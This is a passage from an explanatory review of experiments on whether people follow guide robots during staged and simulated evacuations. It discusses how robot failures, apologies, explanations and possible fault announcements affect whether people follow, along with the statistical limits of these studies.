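Then the robot lit up and gave directions as if it were working. Its directions were very clear because its arms came from earlier design studies with 368 participants. According to Wagner's slides, those studies found that a robot's motion alone was not enough to convey an instruction, while several arms made it easy to understand. Participants in the broken-robot group therefore had to weigh a remark they remembered against a signal the team had designed to be as clear as it could.

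The easiest way to reconcile the notice with the robot's behaviour is to assume that somebody had fixed the robot, which isn't a foolish assumption. By the standard of the earlier two-exit example, a participant who was at least 70% sure of the repair, and thought that a repaired robot would be right, had good reason to go where it pointed. Because the experiment tested a notice of a past fault that the robot's present behaviour contradicted, the fact that participants followed the robot is weak evidence that people ignore warnings.

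The notice also came from a person, which should have made it more persuasive than a robot's report of its own fault, because a listener can believe an experimenter without trusting the robot at all. But it also told participants that somebody was looking after the robot, so they could more easily imagine that it had been repaired. A robot that announces a fault during the alarm leaves no time for a repair, and it can also lower its arms as it speaks.

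These considerations support different conclusions, and five participants are too few to settle the matter. If a notice like the experimenter's made 45% of people abandon the robot, five people in a row would still follow it one time in 20. The result is therefore, at most, evidence that such a notice turns away fewer than about half of the people who hear it. Everyone who heard the notice had also watched the robot break down, so even a much larger group would not have separated the effects of the two. That would take a second group that saw the same breakdown but heard no comment.

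The condition is fairly close to an ordinary situation in which office staff mention on Monday that the guide robot is out of order, and a fire breaks out on Thursday. The Georgia Tech result is some reason to doubt that Monday's warning would protect anyone if the robot then came on and started pointing. It is safer to ensure that a robot with a known fault cannot switch itself on.

### Why people followed, and what a warning could change

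The researchers considered several explanations for their results, and these lead to different expectations about warnings. One is that participants did not think the robot's behaviour on the walk predicted its behaviour in the fire. They may have thought that finding a meeting room and finding an exit were separate skills, or that a robot labelled for emergencies would be better at them. A warning about the current route would address this because participants would not have to infer anything from the earlier walk.

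Another possibility is that people saw no real danger. The emergency scored low for realism, according to Wagner's slides, although participants' ratings of their own confusion changed noticeably. Some participants dismissed the smoke as part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled it but did not feel in immediate danger. These people would have seen little risk in following a broken robot, so a warning that it was lost would have given them little reason to stop. Warnings tested in this corridor could therefore fail for reasons that would not apply in a real fire. However, Wagner and colleagues note that participants followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic.

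The team also suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. The 2018 article cites earlier research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted most instructions. If participants followed the robot for that reason, a fault announcement might work well if it is phrased as an order, because they should accept "Go back the way you came" as readily as they accept a pointing arm.

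Few participants noticed the exit sign, but all of them knew the door they had entered through. When visitors have recently entered a building, a robot might do better to direct them to the door they came in through than to "the marked exit", provided the fire hasn't reached that door.

According to the Christian Science Monitor, the researchers also guessed that participants may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought they had to in order to finish the study, and that young university students may trust technology more than other people do. Politeness and a wish to finish would inflate the number who follow a silent robot. They could also inflate the effect of a warning, because a participant trying to do what the researchers want would presumably obey a robot that says "Do not follow me".

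Asking participants whether they trusted the robot did not resolve this. In response, 81% indicated that they trusted it because they had followed it. Wagner and colleagues interpret this as reasoning after the fact, with people working out their answer from what they had just done. If so, the answers add little to what the choice of exit had already shown. Wagner and colleagues also question whether trust was involved at all, since people who notice only the robot have not chosen between two routes.

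### The smoke alarm at Penn State

Wagner later moved to Penn State, where his group staged a second evacuation with more people. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) studied whether people follow a guide robot, how long they wait and how quickly they get out. They ran 112 participants and report that 95.28% followed the robot to a distant and less familiar exit.

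No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the calculation probably leaves out six participants. If so, five people did not follow.

*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the procedure, for one condition with 14 people. Participants earned $50 and expected to read a paper and answer questions about it. They knew the study involved a robot. At the entrance to an office floor, an experimenter introduced them to a four-wheeled robot with two arms and then left. The robot, which a researcher drove by remote control, led them to a room and gestured towards a cubicle.

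Four minutes after the participant sat down, an experimenter set off the smoke alarms. The robot turned and pointed to the door of the room. The participant could follow the robot to an exit they had never used or go back to the one they had come in by. Both exits had signs, there was no smoke in the corridor, and the researchers gave no reason to prefer either exit.

This condition tested shepherding, with one robot for each person. Two of the 14 people did not follow, a larger share than in the study as a whole. If those 14 are among the 106, only three of the other 92 did not follow. The difference may mean little, because two refusals among 14 people are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from a few per cent to about 40%.

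In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023), some participants evacuated in groups, and others met a relay of three robots instead of a single robot. People waited about equally long before leaving in every condition, but they got out faster with the relay.

The result supports one part of the Georgia Tech study, at a second site and with better-paid participants. The 14 participants were 20 to 65 years old, so not all were of student age. Most people will follow a guide robot past the familiar exit, even without smoke to discourage them from using it. But only about 12% followed in the trial mentioned earlier, so this isn't true of every robot and building.

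The 95% figure from Penn State is not evidence of overtrust, because the robot led people to a working exit and, in the procedure that Nayyar and colleagues describe, had done nothing to make anyone doubt it. For the study of warnings, the figure is best read as a baseline. It shows how strong the tendency to follow can be before a robot signals a fault, and how far a successful warning would have to reduce it.

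The two extra features of the design, groups and relays, would complicate any warning. Nayyar and Wagner report that in their earlier simulations people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. If the same holds in a corridor, a fault announcement might need to persuade only the first few people, because the rest would follow them. It could just as easily fail for everyone because the person in front didn't hear it. In a relay, one robot might announce a fault while two others are still pointing. Evacuees could reasonably follow the other two, but they would be wrong to do so if all three robots were using the same outdated map.

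Nayyar and Wagner also listed variations they intended to try next: a robot that changes its directions halfway through the evacuation, one that has to lead people through a closed door, one whose directions the experimenters' accomplices ignore, and one that tells people to shelter where they are. None of these robots announces a fault. The change of directions comes nearest, because it implies that the robot's first route was wrong. But people who comply with the new directions are still following the robot, whereas people who comply with a fault announcement stop following it.

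The group also used its recordings to build a model of how evacuees move. Given the positions of the robot and the person a quarter of a second earlier, the model predicted the person's position to within about 10 centimetres on average. In a simulated building with different dimensions, the average error was 6.7 metres. A robot could use such predictions to check whether somebody is still behind it after it has told them to leave, and repeat the message if they are. The existing model would be poorly suited to this because Nayyar and colleagues excluded the two people who did not follow the robot, so its data did not show how people move when they abandon one.

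### What a direct test would need

Physical experiments of this sort are slow and awkward. Real emergencies are too rare and unpredictable for researchers to stage them there, and ethics boards do not let them put participants in real danger. A staged emergency can surprise each person only once, so the Penn State team excluded anyone who had taken part in its earlier studies, along with close acquaintances of the experimenters. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) also notes that people who know they are in an experiment are hard to convince that a sham emergency is real. The Georgia Tech and Penn State researchers had begun to build virtual emergencies partly for that reason.

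Testing the effect of a fault announcement would take a manageable number of participants. Suppose 95% of people follow a silent robot and a fault announcement lowers this to 75%. Researchers would need about 50 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each group would be ten times the size of Georgia Tech's broken-robot condition, but the total would be slightly smaller than the number of people Penn State recruited. The same robot could lead both groups towards the same unfamiliar exit, with the announcement as the only difference.

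A third group would be worth the expense. If the robot lowers its arms when it speaks, people might leave because of the words or because the robot has stopped pointing. A study could separate the two by comparing a robot that speaks and keeps pointing, one that speaks and lowers its arms, and one that lowers its arms in silence. This would also show whether the announcement adds anything to switching the robot off.

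## Online simulations in which the robot fails without comment

Online simulations cost much less than staging a fire. Participants sit at home and steer through a virtual building with the arrow keys, so researchers can test more people and more kinds of failure. In the maze and crowd experiments described here, the robot makes mistakes but never mentions them. The experiments show how much a failure alone discourages people from following the robot, and a fault announcement would have to discourage them more than that to be useful.

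### Two mazes, with money or survival at stake

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants had to find the exits of two different mazes, each resembling an office floor. Before each maze, they chose whether to have a robot guide them.

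Some participants got a good robot, which could reach the exit within 30 seconds. For others, the robot led them on a roundabout route that took about 90 seconds, or it drove straight to a corner with no exit and stopped there, as a robot with a wrong map might. Each robot performed the same way in both rounds, but participants didn't know it would.

In the first experiment, 106 participants could earn a $1 bonus by finding the exit within 30 seconds. After that the bonus shrank, reaching zero at 90 seconds. In the second experiment, 129 participants faced a simulated emergency and "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. This time the robot had waving arms and a sign identifying it as an emergency guide.

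For each type of robot, the researchers analysed 30 people who had chosen to use it in the first round. The table shows what they did and reported in the second round.

| | Good robot | Robot that had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus: chose the robot again | 83% | 70% |
| Bonus: reported trusting it | 80% | 40% |
| Survival: chose the robot again | 97% | 50% |
| Survival: reported trusting it | 90% | 35% |

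When money was at stake, self-reported trust fell by 53% after a failure, but second-round use was only 13 percentage points lower than for the good robot. That difference was not statistically significant, though the groups were too small to rule out a true gap of 30 points. When survival was at stake, trust again fell by 53%, and use fell by 50%, compared with 3% after a success. Participants' choices also matched their stated trust more closely in the emergency, where the second-round correlation was about 0.75, compared with 0.42 in the bonus experiment.

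Robinette and colleagues conclude that people who lose trust in a robot are more likely to stop using it when the risk is higher. Each experiment is good evidence about its own scenario, but the comparison between them is weaker because the team changed both the robot's appearance and the level of risk.

The emergency also made people warier from the start. About 85% accepted the robot in the first round of the bonus experiment, compared with 70% in the emergency. Many of those who refused in the emergency wrote that they were unwilling to trust a machine with their lives. The analysis leaves out these most sceptical people because it covers only those who accepted the robot, yet half of those who accepted still stopped using it after one failure.

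The trust figures are harder to interpret than the choices because participants finished each maze before saying whether they had trusted the robot. Anyone who used a faulty robot twice had therefore seen it fail twice before answering the second time. Hindsight may explain some of the gap between trust and use in the bonus experiment.

### Why the kind of failure made no difference

A robot that never reached the exit lost no more trust than one that got there late, contrary to what Robinette and colleagues had expected. In the bonus experiment, 21 of 30 people chose the robot again after each kind of failure, and 12 of 30 reported trusting it. In the simulated emergency, 47% chose the robot again after it took a roundabout route, and 53% did after it stopped in the wrong place. They infer that people care about whether a robot failed, not how it failed.

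The time limits may be a simpler explanation. The circuitous robot took about 90 seconds to reach the exit, but the emergency lasted only 60, so its followers ran out of time. The other robot stopped after about 30 seconds, at least 30 seconds from the exit, so its followers had almost no chance of getting out in time either. In the bonus experiment, the circuitous robot reached the exit just as the bonus ran out. Participants who judged the robot by their own result had little reason to distinguish between the failures.

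Each group also had only 30 people, so a true difference of 20 points in the emergency could easily have gone undetected. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), an earlier technical report on the same experiments, calls the exact match in the bonus experiment "presumably a statistical artifact". The result is therefore weak evidence that people would treat "I am taking a long way round" and "I do not know where the exit is" as the same message. The difference matters in a real building because a robot that takes a long way round still gets people out.

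### Returning to a robot they did not trust

According to the technical report, 26% of participants in the second round of the bonus experiment used a robot they did not report trusting, compared with 12% in the emergency. Their written comments help explain why.

Of the 60 people whose robot had failed in the bonus experiment, 42 chose it again, and 20 of those did not report trusting it. Twelve of the 20 gave curiosity as their reason, and only two thought the robot was still better than searching alone. In the emergency, ten people returned to a failed robot without reporting trust in it, eight of them out of curiosity.

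Following the robot out of curiosity makes sense when the worst outcome is losing a dollar or seeing a message that time has run out. In the bonus experiment, 55 participants said money motivated them most, 25 said time and 24 said fun. Few people in a burning building would follow a robot they distrust to see what it does next, so these experiments probably exaggerate how often people knowingly rely on one.

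The 22 people who returned to a failed robot and did report trusting it gave reasons that would apply better to a real fire. Seven thought it did better than they would have alone, six expected it to improve, and another six had not realised that it had performed badly.

Participants who blamed the first failure on an unusually difficult maze could reasonably expect the robot to improve and try it again. Before the first round, the researchers had told them that people with a good robot typically earned about $1, people with a bad one earned nothing, and people without a robot earned about 50 cents. Given those figures, the robot is worth using if it has a better than even chance of doing well. The emergency instructions implied a similar threshold, since they said that about half of people survived without a robot.

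Most of these people already knew that the first round had gone badly, so a message about the robot's current condition would have helped them more than an admission of that failure. The message "I still cannot find exits reliably" would have been true, because the robot always failed again.

### Faults that people did not recognise

Besides the two failures used in the published experiments, the team tried four others in pilot studies. It dropped them because participants took too long to realise that anything was wrong, or never realised it.

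One robot circled an obstacle, and participants needed several laps to see that it had failed. Another drove round a large part of the building, and nobody could recognise the loop until the robot had completed it, which could take several minutes. A third searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. The last robot nearly reached the exit but kept driving into a wall, and participants did not understand that it had failed because they did not realise it was hitting the wall.

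People can therefore watch a fault without recognising it. From behind, a robot searching for an exit may look just like one taking a long route to it. Even with the failures that the team kept, comments from eight of the 120 people who experienced them across the two experiments indicated that they had not noticed the poor performance. Two people in the emergency considered the robot that took a circuitous route trustworthy because it moved quickly.

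Some participants had not worked out in 15 minutes that the robot could not find the exit, which it could have told them in two seconds. This is the best argument in these studies for an explicit signal. A robot could detect some of these faults fairly easily, such as when its wheels turn without moving it forward or when it finishes a search without finding an exit. The case is weaker for a robot that stops in the wrong corner because its map is wrong, since its software may detect nothing even though the person behind it can see that there is no exit.

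The team did not add announcements to the pilot studies, so there is no evidence on whether the people following the searching robot would have left it after hearing one. Robinette and colleagues suggest developing ways for a robot to communicate when people should or should not trust it.

The researchers used the pilots to select failures that people could recognise, and the 50% fall in use in the main results followed those failures. More people would probably keep following a silent robot after a less obvious fault, such as the collision with the wall.

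### A crowd running the other way

In the mazes, anyone who turned down the robot had to search alone. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2019) gave some participants the option of following other people instead. They recruited 480 online workers and divided them into eight groups of 60. A robot led each participant to a meeting room in a virtual office, either directly or with an obviously mistaken figure-eight detour around an office. After participants answered a short survey, a message announced an emergency.

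Participants had 40 seconds on a timer to get out. The robot directed them to the right, while in half of the groups a crowd of computer-controlled figures ran to the left. The exits were equally far away, and neither was visible from where participants stood. Some groups had a single shepherding robot and others had a relay of three robots. The table shows the percentage who followed the robot's directions.

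| | Shepherding | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake, crowd | 12% | 3% |

When a shepherding robot had made a mistake and a crowd ran the other way, about 78% of participants followed the crowd, 12% followed the robot, and the remaining 10% or so ended up in neither corridor. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) report the crowd figure in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, and used this group as the baseline when they later added messages to the simulation.

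After the mistake, the shepherding robot lost 15 points without a crowd, a drop small enough to be chance, and 33 points with one. A poor record seems to matter more when people have someone else to follow, which fits the earlier two-exit calculation, where doubt about the robot changes the decision only if another option looks better. The pattern is only suggestive, because with groups of 60 the difference between the two drops could also be chance. Nayyar and Wagner did not test the crowd's effect for significance because, they argued, its movement gave participants information that the other groups lacked.

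If the pattern is real, it supports naming another exit in the robot's warning. But a running crowd is probably more persuasive than an exit sign, since the runners might know something about the danger, and an evacuee who hears "Use the marked exit" in an empty corridor has no crowd to follow.

Both exits were equally distant and nothing in the simulation made one safer, so neither choice was a mistake. The study therefore does not show that following the crowd was wise, and the 12% who stayed with the robot were not necessarily overtrusting it. In a real building, the crowd may be heading for a jammed door, which is one of the problems guide robots are meant to solve. A fault announcement, especially a false one, could then send more people into the jam.

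The pull is not always this strong. *Evacuating in Virtual Reality* (Terfurth, Burkard and Gerhold, 2025) describes some experiments in which people followed crowds and others in which they ignored or avoided them. In the paper's own small study, 20 people wearing headsets had to leave a virtual open-air concert, and about 65% chose the exit that most of the virtual crowd was using.

Nayyar and Wagner's survey may also have increased the effect of the robot's mistake, because participants had to assess the robot's performance and give reasons just before the emergency. Office workers would not normally do this before a fire. Even so, only 64% of participants in pilot studies rated the robot's guidance as bad after the figure-eight detour.

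### What a simulation on a home computer can show

Online experiments are good for comparing conditions because researchers can change one feature at a time and recruit dozens of people per group, from a more varied population than the usual university students. Researchers can also discover cheaply that people misread a certain fault, as the Georgia Tech team did with the robot at the wall. But the percentages from these experiments are a poor guide to how many people would follow a robot in a real corridor.

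After a roundabout walk, 60% of online participants followed the shepherding robot when there was no crowd, whereas all 13 participants did in the staged fire of 2016. If the true rate in the staged fire had been 60%, the chance of all 13 following would have been about 1 in 750. When the robot had made no mistake, 75% of online participants followed it, compared with the 95% that Nayyar and colleagues recorded during a real smoke alarm at Penn State. The buildings, exits and procedures also differed, so running the study online may not explain the whole gap. Wagner reports that the group's physical experiments to check its earlier simulations gave "mixed results".

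Both comparisons suggest that people abandon a robot more readily in online simulations than in person. A fault announcement that works online might therefore fail in a real building, so researchers would need to test it there before relying on it.

The mazes made it especially easy to leave the robot, because participants accepted or declined it on a menu before the round began and never had to walk away from it while it pointed somewhere else. Choosing the robot also did not always mean following it, as one participant chose it and then explored alone for fun.

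Failure had no real consequences, either. The researchers paid everyone in the bonus experiment the full amount afterwards, and people who "died" in the emergency lost only the game. Some participants still took the simulation seriously. One wrote, "Burning building, needed to get out", and almost everyone who failed to survive the first round vowed to survive the second. Others compared it to chasing a high score. Wagner argues that the fight-or-flight response, which strongly affects decisions in emergencies, occurs only when people believe they may be in danger.

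Few researchers have checked choices in virtual emergencies against real ones, according to *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* (2024). One early study it describes compared evacuations of a hotel on a screen with evacuations of the building itself. People made similar choices in some scenarios but not in others. *Information use by humans during dynamic route choice in virtual crowd evacuations* (2015), which tested more than 450 people, does not claim that its findings extend to real buildings.

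Zhang, Paes and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of fire evacuation decision-making in immersive vs. non-immersive virtual reality*, compared the choices of 146 people who left a virtual room with three exits, using either an ordinary screen or a more immersive set-up. Overall, the choices did not differ significantly, but smoke, familiar exits and the behaviour of other evacuees had more influence in the immersive version. Nayyar and Wagner's crowd might therefore have drawn even more people away from the robot if their simulation had been more immersive.

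## Online simulations in which the robot apologises or gives reasons

In the simulations described so far, the robot never mentioned its mistakes. The same researchers also ran versions in which it apologised, promised to do better or gave people a reason to follow it. Several of these messages won back people who had been put off by the mistake, even though the robot had not improved. No message told people to stop following the robot, so the experiments tested nearly the opposite of a warning. They are still relevant to warnings because some of the messages admitted an error, which a robot announcing a fault must also do.

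### An apology before the alarm and during it

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), a robot led online workers through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through and around another room. A message then announced a fire alarm, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

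When the robot displayed no message, 71% of participants followed it after the direct walk and 24% after the detour. Only 36% of those who took the detour thought the robot had guided them well, compared with 98% of those it had led directly.

The other participants also got the detour, then saw one of six speech bubbles above the robot. The table compares each group with the 58 people who got the detour but no bubble. The group sizes are derived from the totals Robinette and colleagues give for their statistical tests.

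| Speech bubble | When it appeared | People | Effect on following |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I promise to be a better guide next time." | After the walk | 25 | Not significant |
| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | After the walk | 34 | Not significant |
| Empty | During the emergency | 38 | Not significant |
| "I promise to be a better guide this time." | During the emergency | 33 | Large rise |
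| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room." | During the emergency | 34 | Large rise |
| "This exit is closer." | During the emergency | 41 | Large rise |

When the robot apologised or made a promise during the emergency, people followed it about as readily as if it had never made a mistake. The apology is more relevant to designing a warning because it only admits a past error, without promising better guidance or giving a reason to expect it. Even so, far more people followed the robot when it apologised as they were choosing an exit than when it said nothing. A fault announcement such as "I took a wrong turn on the way here" would probably also lead more people to follow the robot, even if its designers meant it as a caution.

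People who responded to the apology were not calibrating their trust in any obvious sense. Robots with good maps and robots with bad ones can both display it, and if they are equally likely to do so, then by Bayes' rule the apology does not change the probability of a fault. It may be some evidence of competence, since a robot has to monitor its own performance to know that it was slow, but a robot can time a walk correctly and still be wrong about where the exits are.

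The evidence that early messages do nothing is weaker than it looks in the table. The groups that received early messages were small, and in a later summary by Nayyar and Wagner, 40% of participants followed the robot after an early apology or promise, compared with 79% after a late one. Only 24% followed the silent robot, so an early message may have helped a little. The promise worked significantly better late than early, but the difference between early and late apologies could have been due to chance (p = 0.09).

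Robinette and colleagues had expected timing to make no difference, since only a one-question survey and a short paragraph about the fire separated the two moments. They conjecture that a promise about "next time" has little effect because there may never be a next time, whereas "this time" refers to a decision people are about to make. If so, a warning such as "My map may be out of date" should also have more effect in the corridor, where it concerns the next turn, than during a tour, where it concerns an emergency that may never happen. However, nobody has tested this with a warning, and the promise's wording changed along with its timing.

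The empty speech bubble tested whether a message works merely by drawing attention to the robot. The bubble did not make participants significantly more likely to follow it, so Robinette and colleagues conclude that the message's content matters. They are probably right, but they report no direct comparison between the empty bubble and the apology, and people presumably look longer at a sentence than at an empty bubble.

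The message "This exit is closer" also worked, although the two exits were about the same distance from the meeting room. Participants had a 30-second limit and did not try to verify the claim. Following it did them no harm because the robot's exit was real. A robot with an outdated map could display the same message about an exit that no longer exists, and people would have no more reason to doubt it.

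### Testing why the timing mattered

In *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) repeated the comparison with new participants, changing one or two features at a time. In every group, the robot made its detour and displayed a trust repair message either in the meeting room or during the emergency.

| Version of the experiment | Followed after an early message | Followed after a late message |
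|---|---|---|
| As before | 23% | 70% |
| Shorter survey before the emergency | 33% | 58% |
| No emergency and no visible timer | 42% | 50% |

The first row reproduces the original result. The second row shows a test of whether people forget, using a shorter survey. This leaves less time for the early apology to fade from memory, and less time for the mistake to fade before the late apology. Both figures moved in the direction expected if memory mattered, but each change was small enough to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.32 for both).

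In the last row, participants simply had to leave the building, and the timing of the message made no detectable difference. Nayyar and Wagner compare the choices there to random selection. Testing a fault announcement in a calm building might therefore miss an effect of timing that appears only when people feel they have to hurry.

The team also limited how long the late message stayed on the screen. 68% of people followed the robot when the message lasted five seconds, and 53% did when it lasted three. Nayyar and Wagner take this as evidence that people have to read and understand a message before it affects them. The fall from 70% to 53% could be due to chance, since each group had only about 30 people, but the idea is plausible enough to consider when designing robots. A robot that announces a fault once, in two seconds, while people are coming out of a doorway probably won't warn all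 of them.

### People who missed the message

All these percentages exclude people who could not say afterwards what the robot's message had been. In the 2015 study, participants had to pick the right description from nine. Some wrong answers were plausible, such as a promise when the robot had apologised, and others were not, such as "The robot recited poetry." Robinette and colleagues removed the 29% of the 450 participants who answered incorrectly, which left 319.

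The failure rate among people who saw a speech bubble must have been higher than the overall rate. The two groups without a bubble had no message to misremember, and together they kept 114 people, close to their full number. If the check removed nobody from those groups, about 39% of the people who saw a bubble failed it. In the 2018 study, every group saw a message, and 234 of the 523 people with valid data (45%) failed.

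A participant who failed the check may still have read the apology, acted on it and remembered it a few minutes later as a promise. That confusion is harmless when both messages amount to "please follow me". It would be dangerous, though, for people to mistake the warning "Do not follow me" for another instruction from the robot, which could happen if they only glanced at a screen or heard half the sentence over a siren.

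Suppose 95% of people would follow a silent robot, as at Penn State, and a warning halves that share among those who take it in. If 45% miss the warning, about 69% of all people will still follow the robot. In an experiment that excluded everyone who missed the warning, the figure would be less than 48%. Researchers have good reason to exclude such people when they want to know how a message works, but a real evacuation would include them.

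The exclusions may also have exaggerated the effect of timing. In the standard late condition, the message stayed up for as long as the robot was in view. People who followed the robot could keep reading it, while people who turned towards the exit sign lost sight of it and may have been more likely to fail the check. If everyone excluded from that group had left the robot, only about 38% of the full group followed it, not 70%. That is unlikely, because 68% of the people analysed still followed in the five-second version, where followers could not read the message for much longer than anyone else. The gap between early and late messages is probably real, but smaller than 47 points.

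Unlike the text in these bubbles, speech would reach people who are not looking at the robot. But it is gone once the robot finishes speaking, so a spoken warning needs to be repeated or paired with a sign that stays lit.

### Faults that the robot said it had fixed

Wagner's slides list three more messages from the same office simulation, which the team used in experiments with 844 participants and then 800 more. Two of them are closer to a fault announcement than anything in the 2015 paper. In one, the robot apologised for the delay and added, "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." In the other, it blamed its programmers for giving it "the wrong map of the office" and said it now had the right one.

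The idea came from research on how people forgive one another. Robinette and colleagues cite a study of job candidates with a blemish on their record. Taking the blame ("I was unaware of that law") was somewhat effective when the candidate had been incompetent, and blaming someone else ("My boss pressured me to do it") was effective when the candidate had been dishonest. Getting lost is a failure of competence, so this evidence suggests that the camera explanation should work better than the map explanation.

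Both messages name a fault that would give an evacuee a strong reason to leave the robot, but they also remove that reason, as in "I fixed my camera". People's behaviour after reading them therefore can't show whether they were responding to the fault or to the repair. The slides conclude that apologies and promises can repair trust, and that timing and content both matter, but draw no separate conclusion about the two explanations. The best available evidence on whether an admitted fault discourages people is still the plain apology of 2015, which reassured them.

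An experiment could easily separate the admission of a fault from the repair. During the emergency, one group would read only "I had trouble seeing the room" and another would read the full sentence. If more people followed the robot in both groups, the admission itself would be reassuring, and designers would have to put an explicit instruction in every warning. If more people followed it only when the message included the repair, a bare admission might be safe.

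The third message, "The other exit is blocked", describes the alternative exit instead of the robot. A robot that can report a blockage there could in principle also give a useful warning about one at the exit it recommends. The message would be the most dangerous of the three if the robot were wrong, because it would turn people away from the exit that would have saved them.

### Reasons to follow, including an empty one

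In 2020, Nayyar and colleagues tested whether a robot could draw people away from a running crowd by giving a reason. They reused the office simulation from the crowd experiments, and the robot had already made its detour. Each of four groups of 60 people saw a different version of a sentence that began, "Excuse me, would you like to follow me". They left two people out of the analysis because of technical problems.

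| How the sentence ended | Followed the robot | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No message at all (earlier study) | 7 of 59 | 12% |
| No reason given | 13 of 59 | 22% |
| "because I am a robot?" | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot?" | 19 of 60 | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit?" | 26 of 59 | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" is a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but contains no relevant information. Nayyar and colleagues modelled it on a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people comply more readily with a request when it includes an empty reason. If robots could produce the same effect, a faulty robot could persuade people to follow it by giving an empty reason.

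The experiment does not show that the empty reason had an effect. The fair comparison is with the bare invitation, and those two groups differed by two people. The gap between the empty reason and no message was larger, at 13 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant either. The no-message group also came from the earlier crowd study. The team used the same software and procedure in both studies but recruited the participants separately, so people were not randomly assigned to see a message or no message.

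The results for the informative reasons are firmer. Significantly more people followed the "emergency robot" and the robot that said it knew the closest exit than had followed the silent one. In the new experiment, 44% of people followed the robot that made the claim about the exit, compared with 22% for the robot that only invited them to follow. With no message, 78% of people had followed the crowd. With the claim about the exit, 27 people followed the crowd and 26 followed the robot.

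The robot's claim was again not really true, because the exits were equally distant. The robot had also just taken an obviously wrong route to a meeting room, so people had little reason beyond its own word to think it knew the building. Nayyar and colleagues caution that an explanation can make people trust a robot too much, and that even a vacuous or incorrect one may influence them. They expect placebic explanations to have more effect under the stress of a real evacuation, but because of COVID-19 they had to postpone the physical experiments that might have shown this.

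About 47% reported choosing the robot's guidance, but only 31% of those who saw a message ended up in its corridor. Some people apparently thought they had followed the robot when they had not, or set out to follow it and changed their minds. The team would have overestimated how persuasive the messages were if it had relied on the survey.

In a second experiment, with 120 people, the team compared the short claim about the closest exit with a long explanation. The long version described the emergency and added that the robot had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find the nearest unblocked one. No more people followed the robot after the long message (39%) than after the short one (42%). The long message also added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation, in a simulation where people typically got out in a little over half a minute. A warning that explains the robot's localisation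 system would presumably cause a similar delay. A short warning such as "My map is wrong. Use the exit sign" still gives a reason and a destination.

Giving a reason might well make a warning more effective, as it did for the invitation, but these experiments can't confirm it. The invitation had to persuade people to leave a crowd, whereas a warning in the same corridor would send them where everyone else was already running. A warning could therefore be much less persuasive and still work, and people would be much less likely to resist a false one.

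### Asking people about robots and uncertainty

In more recent online work, researchers have asked people what they would want a robot to tell them. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) described to 50 participants a fire alarm in an unfamiliar office, where a robot says that this is not a drill and asks people to follow it to the assembly point. Of these, 94% said they would comply, typically explaining that they had no idea where else to go or would rather take a chance on the robot than on the fire.

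In a separate study, another 50 people rated several assurances that the robot might add, such as statistics or a promise of safety. Simply repeating the instruction received the top rating most often, from 12 people, but pointing to the evacuation notice received it from 11, and the promise of safety had a higher average. The ratings showed no clear favourite, but the comments showed that people wanted the robot to be brief in a fire.

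Some participants also wanted to know about occasions when the robot had failed or been hacked. This slightly supports fault announcements, since it shows that people consider a robot's record relevant to the choice. But Weerawardhana and colleagues never gave them such a record, so we can't tell whether it would have changed the 94%. Participants suggested that the building's managers could introduce the robot beforehand with signs or emails. An email could explain what a warning from the robot looks like, so that people wouldn't have to work it out during a fire.

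The nearest recent test of stated uncertainty in an emergency involved a chatbot. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, showed 606 people a video in which a first responder asks a chatbot about an unfolding incident. One group learned nothing about the chatbot's reliability. A second learned that it was about 75% correct. A third learned this too, and saw its statements in dark blue where its confidence was about 75% and light blue where it was about 25%. Neither kind of information significantly changed trust in the chatbot.

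Telling participants that the chatbot was right 75% of the time may have failed to lower their trust partly because they already expected slightly less. Those who received no reliability information guessed, on average, that it was right about 69% of the time. The light blue passages did warn participants about particular statements, but a questionnaire about trust in the chatbot as a whole may not have picked up their effect.

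Many participants also failed to register the information, which fits the earlier studies. Only about half of those who had read the 75% figure reported having received information about reliability, rising to about six in ten when the answers were also coloured. Kellij and Kerstholt had already excluded people who hurried through the instructions or did badly on the control questions. The participants were choosing whether to send a team into a building, not which way to run, so the study is better evidence of how easily people overlook a confidence display than of what evacuees would do with one.

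Showing uncertainty can raise trust in a robot when nothing is at stake. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a field study of a robot that asked passers-by for help when it was unsure. In interviews, ten participants said they trusted it more as a result and six reported no significant effect. Trust probably rose because the robot seemed intelligent enough to recognise its limits and ask for help. If an evacuee took "I am not sure that this exit is clear" as a sign of the same intelligence, they might well keep following the robot.

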